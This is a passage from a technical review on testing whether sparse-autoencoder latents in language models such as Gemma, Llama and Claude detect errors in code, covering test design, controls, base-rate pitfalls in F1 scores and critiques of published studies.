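The tester next chooses the activation threshold above which the latent counts as firing. To do this, the tester runs the latent on a separate collection of correct code, with snippets about as long as those in the grid, and records the highest activation in each. The threshold could be the value that only 1% of these snippets exceed. It has to stay fixed from then on, because adjusting it after seeing the faulty snippets can make the latent look better than it is. The tester should also report how often the latent fires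 on correct code in each language, because a latent that fires on nearly all C code would otherwise look very sensitive to bugs in C.

The token where the latent starts firing is also informative. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so the residual stream is identical in both versions until the first token that differs, and any activation before that point is unrelated to the error. In the name error pair, firing should start at `itmes`, or at its last piece if the tokenizer splits the unfamiliar word.

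Python lets an expression inside an open bracket continue on the next line, so a line with a missing closing bracket, such as `return items[len(items) - 1`, is not yet an error when it ends. It becomes one when the code that follows can't continue the expression, such as a new `def`. If the snippet stops at the end of the line and the latent doesn't fire, that is only weak evidence that the latent doesn't cover missing brackets.

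Finally, the tester measures the latent's activation on the code alone and, separately, after any error message. A latent that fires only on the word "Traceback", which opens Python's error reports, detects error messages rather than errors in the code. Presenting the code as a plain file as well as in a terminal session helps, because the model is less likely to predict an error message in a file.

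### Controls

A latent may separate the two versions in every pair and still respond to something other than the error. Four correct versions of `last` help to separate such explanations, and the first two use the harmless typos suggested earlier for the Claude latent:

| Control | Python code | What the latent may respond to if it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name, used consistently | `def last(itmes): return itmes[len(itmes) - 1]` | Odd spelling in names |
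| Typo in a comment | `return items[len(items) - 1]  # last itme` | Typos anywhere in a program |
| Rare but correct code | `return items[~0]` | Unusual code |
| The word "error" in valid code | `def last(errors): return errors[len(errors) - 1]` | Words connected with failure |

The third version works because `~0` equals −1 in Python, and index −1 is the last item. Few programmers would write it this way, so it is a good test of whether a latent merely tracks surprising tokens. Errors tend to be surprising, so such a latent could do well on most of the grid.

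Research on reasoning gives some reason to take the fourth control seriously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with latents that fired much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

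For the remaining latents, Ma and colleagues had a language model write two kinds of counterexamples: text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated it. No latent passed all their tests. "Reasoning" is much vaguer than "undefined name", so error latents may well do better. But the strongest examples for the Claude latent include function names like `hahahaICrash`, which are the same kind of cue as "wait".

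The faulty snippets shouldn't contain cues that give away the error, such as names like `bad_index`. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well latents detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. With the cue words removed, two SAEs that read single tokens, as those for Claude, Gemma and Llama do, detected less than 5% of the cases, while an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text detected 66%. If the snippets in a grid contained cues, the results might similarly overstate how many ordinary bugs a latent detects.

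### A worked grid

The numbers in this grid are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of 20 pairs in which the latent fires on the faulty version but not on the correct one.

| | Syntax error | Name error | Type error | Runtime failure | Logical error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 95 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 71 |
| Java | 90 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 60 | 84 |
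| Average | 92 | 97 | 88 | 87 | 45 | 82 |

The latent never fires on logical errors in C, although its overall rate of 82% suggests a general error detector. The averages for C and for logical errors don't reveal this gap either. The 71% average for C could come from a latent that is slightly worse at detecting every type of error in C, and the 45% average for logical errors could come from one that detects about half of them in any language. Uneven test sets make the problem worse. If most of the snippets were Python programs with undefined names, the overall rate would be close to 100%.

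The latent may fire on some logical errors in C even though that cell is empty. A latent that fires on 14% of them would miss all 20 about 5% of the time. So 20 pairs are enough to establish that the latent misses most of these errors, but not that it misses all of them.

### Rare errors and the F1 score

A grid contains as many faulty snippets as correct ones, whereas most code that people publish works. This difference has a large effect on specificity. Suppose 1 token in 1,000 is faulty, and a latent fires on 50% of faulty tokens and 0.1% of clean ones. A million tokens then include 1,000 faulty ones, of which 500 activate the latent, and 999,000 clean ones, of which 999 do. Only 500 of the 1,499 activations, or a third, fall on errors. In general, if $r$ is the share of faulty tokens, $s$ the sensitivity and $a$ the rate of firing on clean tokens,

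$$\text{specificity} = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)a}$$

With equal numbers of faulty and clean tokens, the same latent would have a specificity of 99.8%. Both figures are correct, but only the earlier one, a third, describes how often the latent is right when it fires on ordinary code. Improving the sensitivity to 100% would raise that figure to a half. Cutting the firing rate on clean tokens to 0.01% would raise it to 83%, which is why a large and varied collection of correct code matters so much.

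Many studies of bug detection summarize their results in an F1 score, which combines specificity (precision, $P$) and sensitivity (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score also depends on the mix of samples. Take a detector that answers "faulty" every time, and let $p$ be the share of samples that are faulty. The detector finds every faulty sample, so $R = 1$. Its answer is right for a share $p$ of the samples, so $P = p$. Its score is therefore

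$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A detector that always answers "faulty" has an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the samples are faulty and 0.89 when 80% are. No detector that ignores the code can be expected to do better. If a detector answers "faulty" at random for a share $q$ of the samples, its precision is about $p$, the share of samples that are faulty, and its recall is about $q$. Its F1 score is then about $2pq/(p+q)$, which increases with $q$ and is highest when the answer is always "faulty".

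A useful latent can still score close to this baseline. Suppose a latent fires on 50% of faulty snippets and 0.1% of correct ones, and half of the snippets are faulty. Its precision is 99.8% and its recall 50%, so its F1 score is 0.67, the same as for a detector that labels every snippet "faulty". Yet the latent finds half of the faulty snippets with almost no false alarms. To tell the two apart, a reader needs recall and the rate of firing on correct code as separate numbers.

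## Error latents in the Gemma and Llama dictionaries

At least two groups have used open dictionaries to study faulty code. One looked for latents that predict whether Gemma 2 2B will solve a programming exercise. The other used latents from Gemma and GPT-2 Small to distinguish buggy Java functions from repaired ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of Llama, where the evidence is mostly automatic latent labels that mention errors.

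The label for each latent in these models gives its layer and its position in that layer's dictionary, so 19/5441 is latent 5441 at layer 19.

### A latent that forecasts failed solutions

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave Gemma 2 2B about 1,000 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each prompt contained a task description, three test cases with the expected results, and a last line reading `# Solution:`. The model wrote a function, picking the most probable token at every step. Tahimic and Cheng counted the function as correct only if it passed all three tests.

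They read the latents at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. For example, one prompt asks for the minimum-cost path through a grid and ends at `# Solution:`, where there is no function yet and so no error to detect. At this point, a latent can only reflect something about the task that predicts failure, such as its difficulty. The error latent in Claude, 1M/1013764, instead responds to faulty code that the model is reading.

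Tahimic and Cheng propose the latent as an alarm for generated code that a developer should review, but it could only flag the exercise, not the broken solution. If the model samples two solutions to the same exercise and only one passes, the latent's activation is the same for both because the prompt is the same. The results also don't separate kinds of mistake, because a missing bracket, a misspelt name and a wrong return value all count as "incorrect".

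To find the latent, Tahimic and Cheng set aside half of the exercises. They dropped every latent that was active more than 2% of the time on a sample of general text, and ranked the rest by a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{fail}} - \mu_{\text{pass}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{fail}}^2/N_{\text{fail}} + \sigma_{\text{pass}}^2/N_{\text{pass}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's activation over the prompts where it fires, and $N$ is the number of prompts in each group. Latent 19/5441 scored highest, with $t = 5.68$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries of this size for the model's 26 layers. If none of these latents had anything to do with failure and $t$ followed a normal curve, the expected number scoring this high would be about 0.003. The latent's link with failure is therefore probably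 real.

The formula favors latents that fire on nearly every prompt and vary in strength. A latent that fired on half of the failing prompts and no passing ones would be much more useful, but the formula would have no passing-prompt average to compare. To cover this case, Tahimic and Cheng also ranked latents by how much more often they fire on failing prompts than on passing ones. The top latent, 25/2853, fired only 20 percentage points more often on failing prompts, and the tokens it makes more likely are mostly variants of the word "eight". They concluded that this ranking had not found a useful latent for incorrect code.

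### The score of a detector that ignores the prompt

On the exercises kept for evaluation, latent 19/5441 had a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 score of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable error detection. But only 29.9% of the model's solutions pass, so a detector that labels every solution faulty would be right 70.1% of the time. Its F1 score, $2p/(1+p)$ with $p = 0.701$, would be 0.824, slightly higher than the latent's.

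The same arithmetic applies to the other two reported scores, for 19/5441 in the instruction-tuned version of the model and for 16/14439, the latent that best predicted correct solutions. The baselines assume that the evaluation exercises have the same pass rate as the whole collection.

| Latent and model | Share of solutions it should flag | F1 if every solution is flagged | F1 of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
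| 19/5441, base model | 70.1% (failing) | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| 19/5441, instruction-tuned model | 61.6% (failing) | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| 16/14439, base model | 29.9% (passing) | 0.460 | 0.504 |

Based on these figures, in a set of 1,000 exercises, 19/5441 would flag about 690 of the 701 that the model fails and about 292 of the 299 that it passes. A developer who relied on it would review nearly everything. If the evaluation exercises were a little easier, with 68% failing, the latent would still flag close to nine in ten of the passing ones.

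Tahimic and Cheng also report an AUROC of about 0.6 for 19/5441, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that the latent is more active on a randomly chosen failing exercise than on a randomly chosen passing one, so guessing would give 0.5. With about 400 evaluation exercises, 0.6 is roughly three standard errors above that. The latent therefore predicts failure somewhat better than chance, but it ranks about four in ten such pairs incorrectly.

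The paper mainly concludes that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. It bases this on the gap between F1 scores of 0.821 for the error latent and 0.504 for the correct-code latent. The baselines show nearly the same gap, because failing solutions are more than twice as common as passing ones. The correct-code latent improves more on its baseline than the error latent does. Of the solutions flagged by the correct-code latent, 16/14439, 36.2% pass, compared with 29.9% of all solutions. Of those flagged by the error latent, 19/5441, 70.3% fail, compared with 70.1% of all solutions. Both latents have an AUROC of about 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with an asymmetry.

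The pass rate also explains a result that looks like robustness. When Tahimic and Cheng raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, the F1 score of 19/5441 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. The activation at the last prompt token doesn't depend on the temperature, because the model has not yet chosen any tokens. Only the solutions change, and more of them fail at high temperatures. If about 97% failed at the highest setting, answering "faulty" every time would also score 0.986.

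It isn't clear what 19/5441 responds to. Tahimic and Cheng found several spellings of "none" among the tokens that its direction makes more likely, and interpreted the latent as an anomaly detector. They took foreign-language tokens on the same list as a sign that the latent mixes unrelated concepts, although one of those tokens is the Japanese word for "none". A simpler explanation for the tokens may be that "none" is a natural thing to write after `# Solution:` if one has no solution.

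Neuronpedia gives the latent a quite different automatic label, "structural elements or formatting cues in text". That would fit Tahimic and Cheng's prompts, which all end with the same heading. The latent is above its threshold on about 98% of them, though it passed the filter for latents that rarely fire on general text. Perhaps it responds to the heading, and a little more strongly when the exercise is hard. Running it on finished functions, some correct and some faulty, would directly test whether it has anything to do with errors in code.

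Adding the direction of another latent, 16/11225, to the residual stream fixed 4.04% of the failing solutions but broke 14.66% of the passing ones. At the base model's pass rate, this is a net loss of about 15 solutions per 1,000.

### Buggy and repaired Java functions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* comes closer to error detection because the models read finished code. The study uses pairs of buggy and patched functions from three datasets and includes only bugs confined to a single function. Defects4J and GitBug-Java contain real bugs from open-source projects, while the Java version of HumanEval contains deliberately inserted bugs.

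The researchers ranked each layer's latents by how much they differed between the two versions, then passed the top ones to a random forest. This classifier combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the activations and outputs "buggy" or "not buggy". The researchers trained the forest on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| Dataset | Bugs | Functions in the test set (calculated) | Best reported F1 | Model |
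|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 36 | 0.89 | Gemma |
| Defects4J | 488 | about 195 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval (Java) | 162 | about 65 | 0.67 | Gemma |

Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so labeling every function buggy gives an F1 score of 0.67. The HumanEval result is no higher than that, although a useful classifier could also score 0.67.

Both scores, 0.76 and 0.89, beat the baseline. The score of 0.89 comes from the smallest test set and amounts to about four mistakes in 36 functions, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 96%. The researchers also tried many layers and numbers of latents, and they describe no third set of functions for choosing among them. If they picked the combination with the best test score, 0.89 is somewhat too high.

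These scores come from combinations of latents, so they don't show that any single latent detects bugs. A random forest can combine latents for null checks, loops and string handling to make a fair guess about whether someone has repaired a function. For example, patches often add a missing check, so a classifier could learn that functions with more checks tend to be the repaired ones. An inserted bug may leave fewer such traces, which might be why HumanEval was harder. But classifiers using word frequencies did worse than Gemma's latents on all three datasets, so word frequencies don't explain the whole result.

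The researchers describe two single latents in more detail. Latent 6111 in a GPT-2 Small dictionary is active in a function that builds a database address. The faulty version adds a slash before checking whether there is a database name to put after it. In simplified form:

```java
// faulty
url += "/";
if (hasName) { url += dbname; }

// patched
if (hasName) { url += "/" + dbname; }
```

The faulty version runs without raising an error but returns an address with a stray slash at the end, so the error is logical. The latent is most active around the places where the function joins pieces of text. The researchers take this as a sign that the model locates the critical region, but the patched version joins text there too, as do many correct functions. The slash also comes before the check for the name, so at that token the model has at most partial evidence that something is wrong.

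Latent 1987 in Gemma has a similar problem. In a function that chooses between kinds of quotation mark, it fires on the tokens of the condition. Most conditions in published code are correct, so one would want to know how often the latent fires on correct ones.

It also sits at layer 0, directly after the first of the model's 26 layers, where information has passed between tokens only once. The researchers found that a few latents at this layer had most of the influence in Gemma's random forest, and suggest that Gemma already encodes meaningful properties of code there. A latent this early seems more likely to respond to short patterns of tokens, because detecting a wrong condition usually requires information about what the rest of the function does, and a single layer can compute little of that.

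The researchers raise a related doubt, that the classifiers could be using superficial patterns in the code. They cite Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents that scored about as well on automatic interpretability as those from trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing about bugs, so anything its latents pick up comes from the text or the architecture. Repeating the classifier experiment on an untrained Gemma would be a good control, but the researchers leave the question to further work.

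The researchers also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Scores usually dropped, and GPT-2 Small lost more than Gemma when the test functions came from HumanEval. All three datasets are in Java, and the classifiers only labeled functions as "buggy" or "not buggy". The researchers list other programming languages and finer categories of bug as future work.

### Latents with error labels

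The remaining candidates come from Neuronpedia, where several automatic labels for Gemma and Llama latents mention errors in code.

| Neuronpedia page | Model | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| 0/6501 | Gemma 2 2B | references to errors and error handling in coding contexts |
| 14/41 | Gemma 2 2B | errors and error handling concepts in programming contexts |
| 1/8375 | Gemma 2 9B | instances of errors and error-related messages in the text |
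| 12/2056 | Gemma 2 9B | references to exceptions or errors in code |
| 31/9279 | Gemma 3 12B | raising or throwing errors |
| 15/26820 | Llama 3.1 8B | code syntax errors and issues in programming logic |
| 50/34071 | Llama 3.3 70B | programming error types |
| 50/64918 | Llama 3.3 70B | failure or error conditions |

Most of the Gemma labels are about code that deals with errors, which is a normal part of a correct program. This Python snippet turns a piece of text into a number and falls back on zero if that fails:

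```python
try:
    value = int(text)
except ValueError:
    value = 0
```

A latent for "references to exceptions or errors in code" should fire even on correct code that contains such references. The line `return itmes[len(itmes) - 1]` misspells the function's parameter, `items`, but contains no error-handling vocabulary. If their labels are accurate, many of the error latents in the Gemma and Llama dictionaries may not fire on this line.

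Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights shows which tokens the latent makes more likely. For latent 1/8375 in Gemma 2 9B, the top five are spellings of "error", followed by "Disease" with almost as high a score, so the common theme isn't faulty code. This list is weak evidence of what the latent does, because the latent sits near the start of the model and dozens of later layers can change its effect.

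Neuronpedia has three labels for another Gemma latent, covering error handling, exceptions and "stack traces and error messages". A stack trace is the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. The latent promotes "stack" and "StackTrace", which supports the last label. It fires on 0.034% of tokens. It could well represent error reports rather than faulty code.

Different language models wrote different labels for latent 31/9279 in Gemma 3 12B. One label is "raising or throwing errors", which programmers do on purpose. Another describes mentions of runtime errors and exception handling, with "On Error GoTo" as an example. That phrase comes from Visual Basic, so the latent may not be tied to Python or Java, but it is again about handling an error.

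Only latent 15/26820 in Llama 3.1 8B has a label that clearly names mistakes. It would be interesting if the label were right, since Templeton and colleagues list neither syntax errors nor faulty logic among the cases they found for Claude. But GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the label from examples in SlimPajama, a large text collection that includes many questions from programming forums. People who ask for help there usually write that their code has a syntax error before pasting it. A latent that fires on such posts would get the same label without detecting anything in the code.

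The samples behind these labels are also fairly small. For latent 34071 in Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia used 10,000 passages of 128 tokens from chatbot conversations, or 1.28 million tokens. For the Llama 3.1 8B latent, it used about 3.1 million tokens. Samples of this size will contain ordinary Python typos but probably no off-by-one mistakes in Scheme, so those mistakes probably didn't influence the labels.

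### Replications on Llama

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) set out to repeat the main results of "Scaling Monosemanticity" on Llama 3.1 8B. They mention Anthropic's "code error" feature among the examples in that paper, but they didn't look for a counterpart in Llama. Their main example is a latent for coffee, 18/9463, which they used in place of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

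At least some labels in this dictionary can be trusted. The coffee latent fired on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly on sentences closer to the topic. When the researchers amplified it, the model's stated favorite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. They also found that latents for regret, hypothetical statements and lists matched their labels.

The failures are more relevant to error latents. Latent 29/30028 is labeled "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff" and so also fires on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labeled "errors in code" could similarly depend on the word "error". Steering might not reveal this, because amplifying a latent for the word would probably also make the model write error messages.

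Labels were also poor at distinguishing similar latents. Five latents in layer 18 have descriptions that mention coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to fit each description and measured all five latents on every list. On the list written for "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences", the latent with that label came fourth. The three Llama labels in the table are no more precise, so "programming error types" and "failure or error conditions" may not divide up errors in the way their wording suggests. Only a test on the same snippets could show how these latents differ.

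Another latent at layer 18, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, fires on whatever follows "cup of", including "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. An error latent could depend just as much on context. It might fire on a misspelt name after a Python prompt but not on the same name in a source file.

They also found that some latents fire on more than 90% of all tokens, including one whose label mentions programming symbols and another whose label mentions climate change. Such a latent fires on every faulty snippet, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it detects errors. Other latents are far more active on the marker that opens every text than on any word after it. Tests that record the highest activation in each snippet should exclude this marker, because otherwise they will record its value every time for these latents.

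Ronge and colleagues worked from examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. The failures they found are a reason to check any error label before relying on it, but they don't show what share of Llama's labels is wrong. None of the tests involved faulty code.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire's account of its larger Llama dictionary, presents a map on which latents for related concepts lie close together. It mentions several clusters about programming but names no latent for code errors. In Goodfire's experience, small dictionaries with few active latents are best for steering, while classification probably benefits from larger ones. Finding faulty code is a classification task, so a dictionary that suits steering may not contain the best error latent obtainable from Llama.

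Nobody appears to have published a test of any Llama latent across several programming languages or several kinds of error. Such a test is still possible, even though Goodfire has withdrawn its own demo and API. Neuronpedia lets users send text to Llama 3.3 70B and get back either one latent's activation or a list of the most active latents. A tester could send both versions of a minimal pair and check latents 34071 and 64918 on each. The lists would also help to find error latents whose labels don't mention errors, because latents are listed by activation alone.

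## Whether one latent covers several programming languages

The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on the misspelt name `rihgt` in Python, C and Scheme, so a single latent covers that typo in three languages. These examples don't show how often it fires on other errors in C or Scheme, or whether it fires at all in other languages such as Go. A dictionary could divide errors among languages in three ways, and each would give different test results.

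| Arrangement | Undefined names in several languages | Clamping in correct code |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | The same latent fires in every language, at similar rates | The model writes an error report in the format of the language at hand |
| One latent per language | A different latent fires in each language | A latent has little effect outside its own language, or brings that language's messages with it |
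| A shared latent with exceptions | The same latent fires in most languages but misses some, or misses certain faults in them | As for a shared latent, except where the latent doesn't normally fire |

An error latent doesn't have to represent the programming language, because other latents can. If a tester clamps a shared error latent in a correct C program, later layers can combine it with the information that the text is C, so the model should write a compiler message. If the model writes a Python traceback instead, the latent's direction probably contains something specific to Python.

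It is hard to establish that a language is an exception, because a latent's low firing rate in that language may be due to chance. Suppose a latent fires on 18 of 20 faulty Python snippets and 14 of 20 faulty JavaScript snippets. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.12, so the gap of 0.20 is only 1.6 standard errors. With 80 snippets per language and the same rates, the gap would be 3.3 standard errors.

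### Why a model might share a latent, or not

A language model learns what helps it predict the next token, and the same mistake often leads to similar text in different programming languages. When code uses an undefined name, Python prints `NameError: name 'rihgt' is not defined`. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, prints `ReferenceError: rihgt is not defined`, and the C compiler GCC reports that `rihgt` is undeclared. All three messages contain the undefined name and a word or phrase meaning "undefined".

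Sharing error directions across languages also requires fewer directions. A model with a separate direction for each of five kinds of error in each of ten languages would need 50. With one direction for each kind of error and one for each language, it would need only 15, and it needs the language directions anyway.

Programming languages can handle the same mistake differently. Reading past the end of a list stops a Python program with an error, but in JavaScript it returns `undefined` and the program continues. A direction that always made the model predict an error message would therefore produce wrong predictions in JavaScript, unless later layers corrected for the language.

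A model trained on little faulty Scheme code is unlikely to learn a direction for Scheme errors alone. It may instead use a direction it learned mostly from Python, or it may not detect Scheme errors at all.

Even if the model's directions overlap, the SAE may give them separate latents. Suppose the model represents an error by one direction of length 1 in Python and another in C, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. A single latent pointing halfway between them misses this share of the squared length in each language:

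$$1 - \frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

The share that a single latent misses is 5% when $c$ is 0.9 and 40% when $c$ is 0.2. Two separate latents would miss nothing, and the sparsity penalty would hardly change because only one of them would be active at any token. Training therefore favors separate latents if the directions differ a lot and the dictionary has room for both.

### The same expression with different verdicts

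Templeton and colleagues tried the misspelt name in three languages, and it is an error in all of them, so those snippets can't show whether the latent depends on each language's rules. A better test uses expressions that are valid in one language but errors in another.

Python raises a TypeError for `"5" + 1`, whereas JavaScript converts the number to text and returns "51". `1 / 0` stops a Python program but yields `Infinity` in JavaScript. A latent that responds to the surface form of these expressions fires in both languages, while one that responds to whether they cause an error fires only in Python.

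A latent that covers only Python would also fire only in Python. To rule this out, the tester needs an error that occurs in both languages, such as an undefined name, and preferably also an expression that only JavaScript rejects, such as `-7 ** 2`, where `**` means "to the power of". Python evaluates this to −49, while JavaScript requires brackets to show whether the minus sign or the power applies first.

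| Code | Python | JavaScript | Latent for surface form fires in | Latent for the language's rules fires in | Python-only latent fires in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undefined name | NameError | ReferenceError | both | both | Python |
| `"5" + 1` | TypeError | "51" | both | Python | Python |
| `1 / 0` | ZeroDivisionError | `Infinity` | both | Python | Python |
| `-7 ** 2` | −49 | SyntaxError | both or neither | JavaScript | neither |

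Adding more languages would make the test harder to pass by accident. Java accepts `"5" + 1` and joins the parts as JavaScript does. C also accepts it, but treats the text as a memory address, so adding 1 moves to the next character. Go is the most useful addition because it rejects the expression, as Python does, even though its code looks more like C or Java.

The model also has to know which language it is reading. A script can settle this in its first line, which specifies the program that should run the file:

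```
#!/usr/bin/env python3
count = "5"
count = count + 1
```

Replacing `python3` with `node` turns the same text into a JavaScript program that runs without an error. But the residual streams now differ from the first line onwards, and the latent may simply be more active in one language. The tester should therefore also run both scripts with the number `5` in place of the text `"5"`, and compare the increases:

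$$\Delta = \left[f_{\text{Python}}(\texttt{"5"}) - f_{\text{Python}}(\texttt{5})\right] - \left[f_{\text{JS}}(\texttt{"5"}) - f_{\text{JS}}(\texttt{5})\right]$$

Suppose the latent's activation in Python is 6 with the text and 0 with the number, while in JavaScript it is 5 with the text and 4 with the number. The text raises the activation by 6 in Python but by only 1 in JavaScript, so $\Delta$ is 5 and the latent distinguishes the two languages quite well. Someone who compared only the scripts with the text, 6 and 5, would miss this difference and conclude that the latent follows surface form.

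Firing in both languages would be harder to interpret than firing in Python alone. JavaScript programmers rarely want "51" when they add 1 to 5, so a latent for probable mistakes could fire there even though the code is legal. The model may also not have learned JavaScript's rule. One can test this by giving the model the expression after a Python prompt and after a Node.js prompt, and checking whether it predicts an error report in Python and "51" in Node.js. If it predicts an error in both, a latent that fires in both may be tracking the model's mistake about JavaScript.

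Nobody appears to have tested whether one error latent covers several programming languages. Templeton and colleagues tried `1 / 0` only at a Python prompt. They also list adding a string to an integer among the latent's training passages, but they don't name the language.

### Steering type predictions across languages

Some evidence on whether programming languages share representations comes from experiments without SAEs. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) studies how StarCoderBase, a family of code models, fills in missing type annotations. In the Python line `def palindrome(s: ___):`, for example, the missing type is `str` because the function treats `s` as text. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, also puts annotations after a colon.

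They started with real code for which the model predicted the type correctly. They then made changes that don't affect how the program runs, such as renaming variables or deleting other annotations, until the model got the type wrong. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made it predict an invented type, `Repository`, instead of `dict`. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the difference between the residual streams at the last token of the original prompt $x^+$ and the edited prompt $x^-$:

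$$\mathbf{t}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\left(A_\ell(x^+) - A_\ell(x^-)\right)$$

Here $A_\ell(x)$ is the stream and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompt pairs. They added these vectors to the model's stream on edited prompts from other programs. The model gets all of these prompts wrong without the vectors. The table gives the share of them that the 1-billion-parameter model got right with the vectors added.

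| Edits | Language of the test prompts | Vector from the same language | Vector from the other language | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | Python | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Renamed types | TypeScript | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Renamed variables | Python | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Renamed variables | TypeScript | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| All edits | Python | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| All edits | TypeScript | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

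Lucchetti and Guha conclude that steering across languages works nearly as well as steering within one, and this holds for renamed types. With all edits combined, however, the vector from the other language achieves a little over half of the same-language vector's improvement over a random vector. For renamed variables, steering has hardly any effect even within one language, and the Python vector does worse on TypeScript than a random one.

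The programs in the study's prompts are correct, and the mistakes are the model's own wrong guesses about types. The study also doesn't examine latents. Python and TypeScript are an easy pair for this task because the type annotation goes in the same place in both, and the researchers always read the residual stream at the same special marker. They warn that the result may not extend to languages with little training text, such as Typed Racket, where the models are poor at predicting types.

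### Neurons that languages share

Two other studies are relevant to whether language models separate programming languages at all. They examined neurons, which are units of the language model itself, and not errors or the latents of an SAE trained on the model.

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate code between programming languages. They applied each model's last step, which scores possible next tokens, to the residual stream at earlier layers. While CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, words such as "until" and "interval" appeared in the middle layers, although neither is a keyword in Java or Rust. The model seems to represent the loop in an intermediate form that belongs to neither language.

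They also measured how often a snippet's residual stream was closer to its own translation's than to any other snippet's. Just before the last layer, this happened about 90% of the time on average across language pairs. But the 581 programs come from a website whose translations keep the same variable names and usually the same comments, so a model could match many of them by their words alone.

Kargaran and colleagues identified candidate language-specific neurons as those that were active much more often in one or two languages than in the rest. They switched these neurons off and measured how much worse the model became at predicting code. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found specific neurons for most languages but not for Java and C#, whose supposedly specific neurons also mattered for other languages. In CodeLlama, only the neurons for English were clearly specific.

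Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that this selection method gave poor results when the model had to write working programs. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the neurons it picked for Python lowered the success rate by 8% in Python and by 36% in JavaScript. They replaced it with a score that multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by how strongly the model's prediction loss depends on that activation:

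$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} |a_k|\,\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_k}{\partial a_k}\right|$$

Here $a_k$ is the neuron's activation on the $k$-th of $N$ code samples in one language, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss on that sample. The researchers counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score in that language was at least 1.5 times its score in any other. The table shows the effect of switching off the Python-specific neurons or the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

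| Model | Neurons switched off | Change in Python success rate | Change in JavaScript success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Python-specific | −82.9% | −77.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | random | −18.4% | −8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Python-specific | −42.9% | −1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | random | −28.6% | −16.1% |

Removing Llama's Python neurons harms its JavaScript performance almost as much as its Python performance, whereas removing Qwen's barely affects its JavaScript. An error latent that covers both languages in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another. Removing random neurons from Qwen harmed its JavaScript more than removing its Python neurons did, which is a reason not to read too much into any single figure.

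Yin and colleagues also compared residual streams for the same algorithm written in different languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the streams were at or near their most similar in layers 8 to 15. A simple classifier was also least accurate at recovering each token's grammatical role in these layers. If Llama has error latents that cover several languages, the dictionaries for these layers are a good place to look. Latent 15/26820, whose automatic label mentions syntax errors, is in the last layer of this range. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B is for layer 19, which is outside it.

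### Latents on code in several languages

Two papers from October 2026 examine SAE latents across programming languages, but neither examines errors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used latents to find a program's translations in XLCoST, a collection of code in seven languages, including JavaScript. They averaged each latent's activation over the program, gave more weight to latents that fire on few programs, and ranked candidates by similarity.

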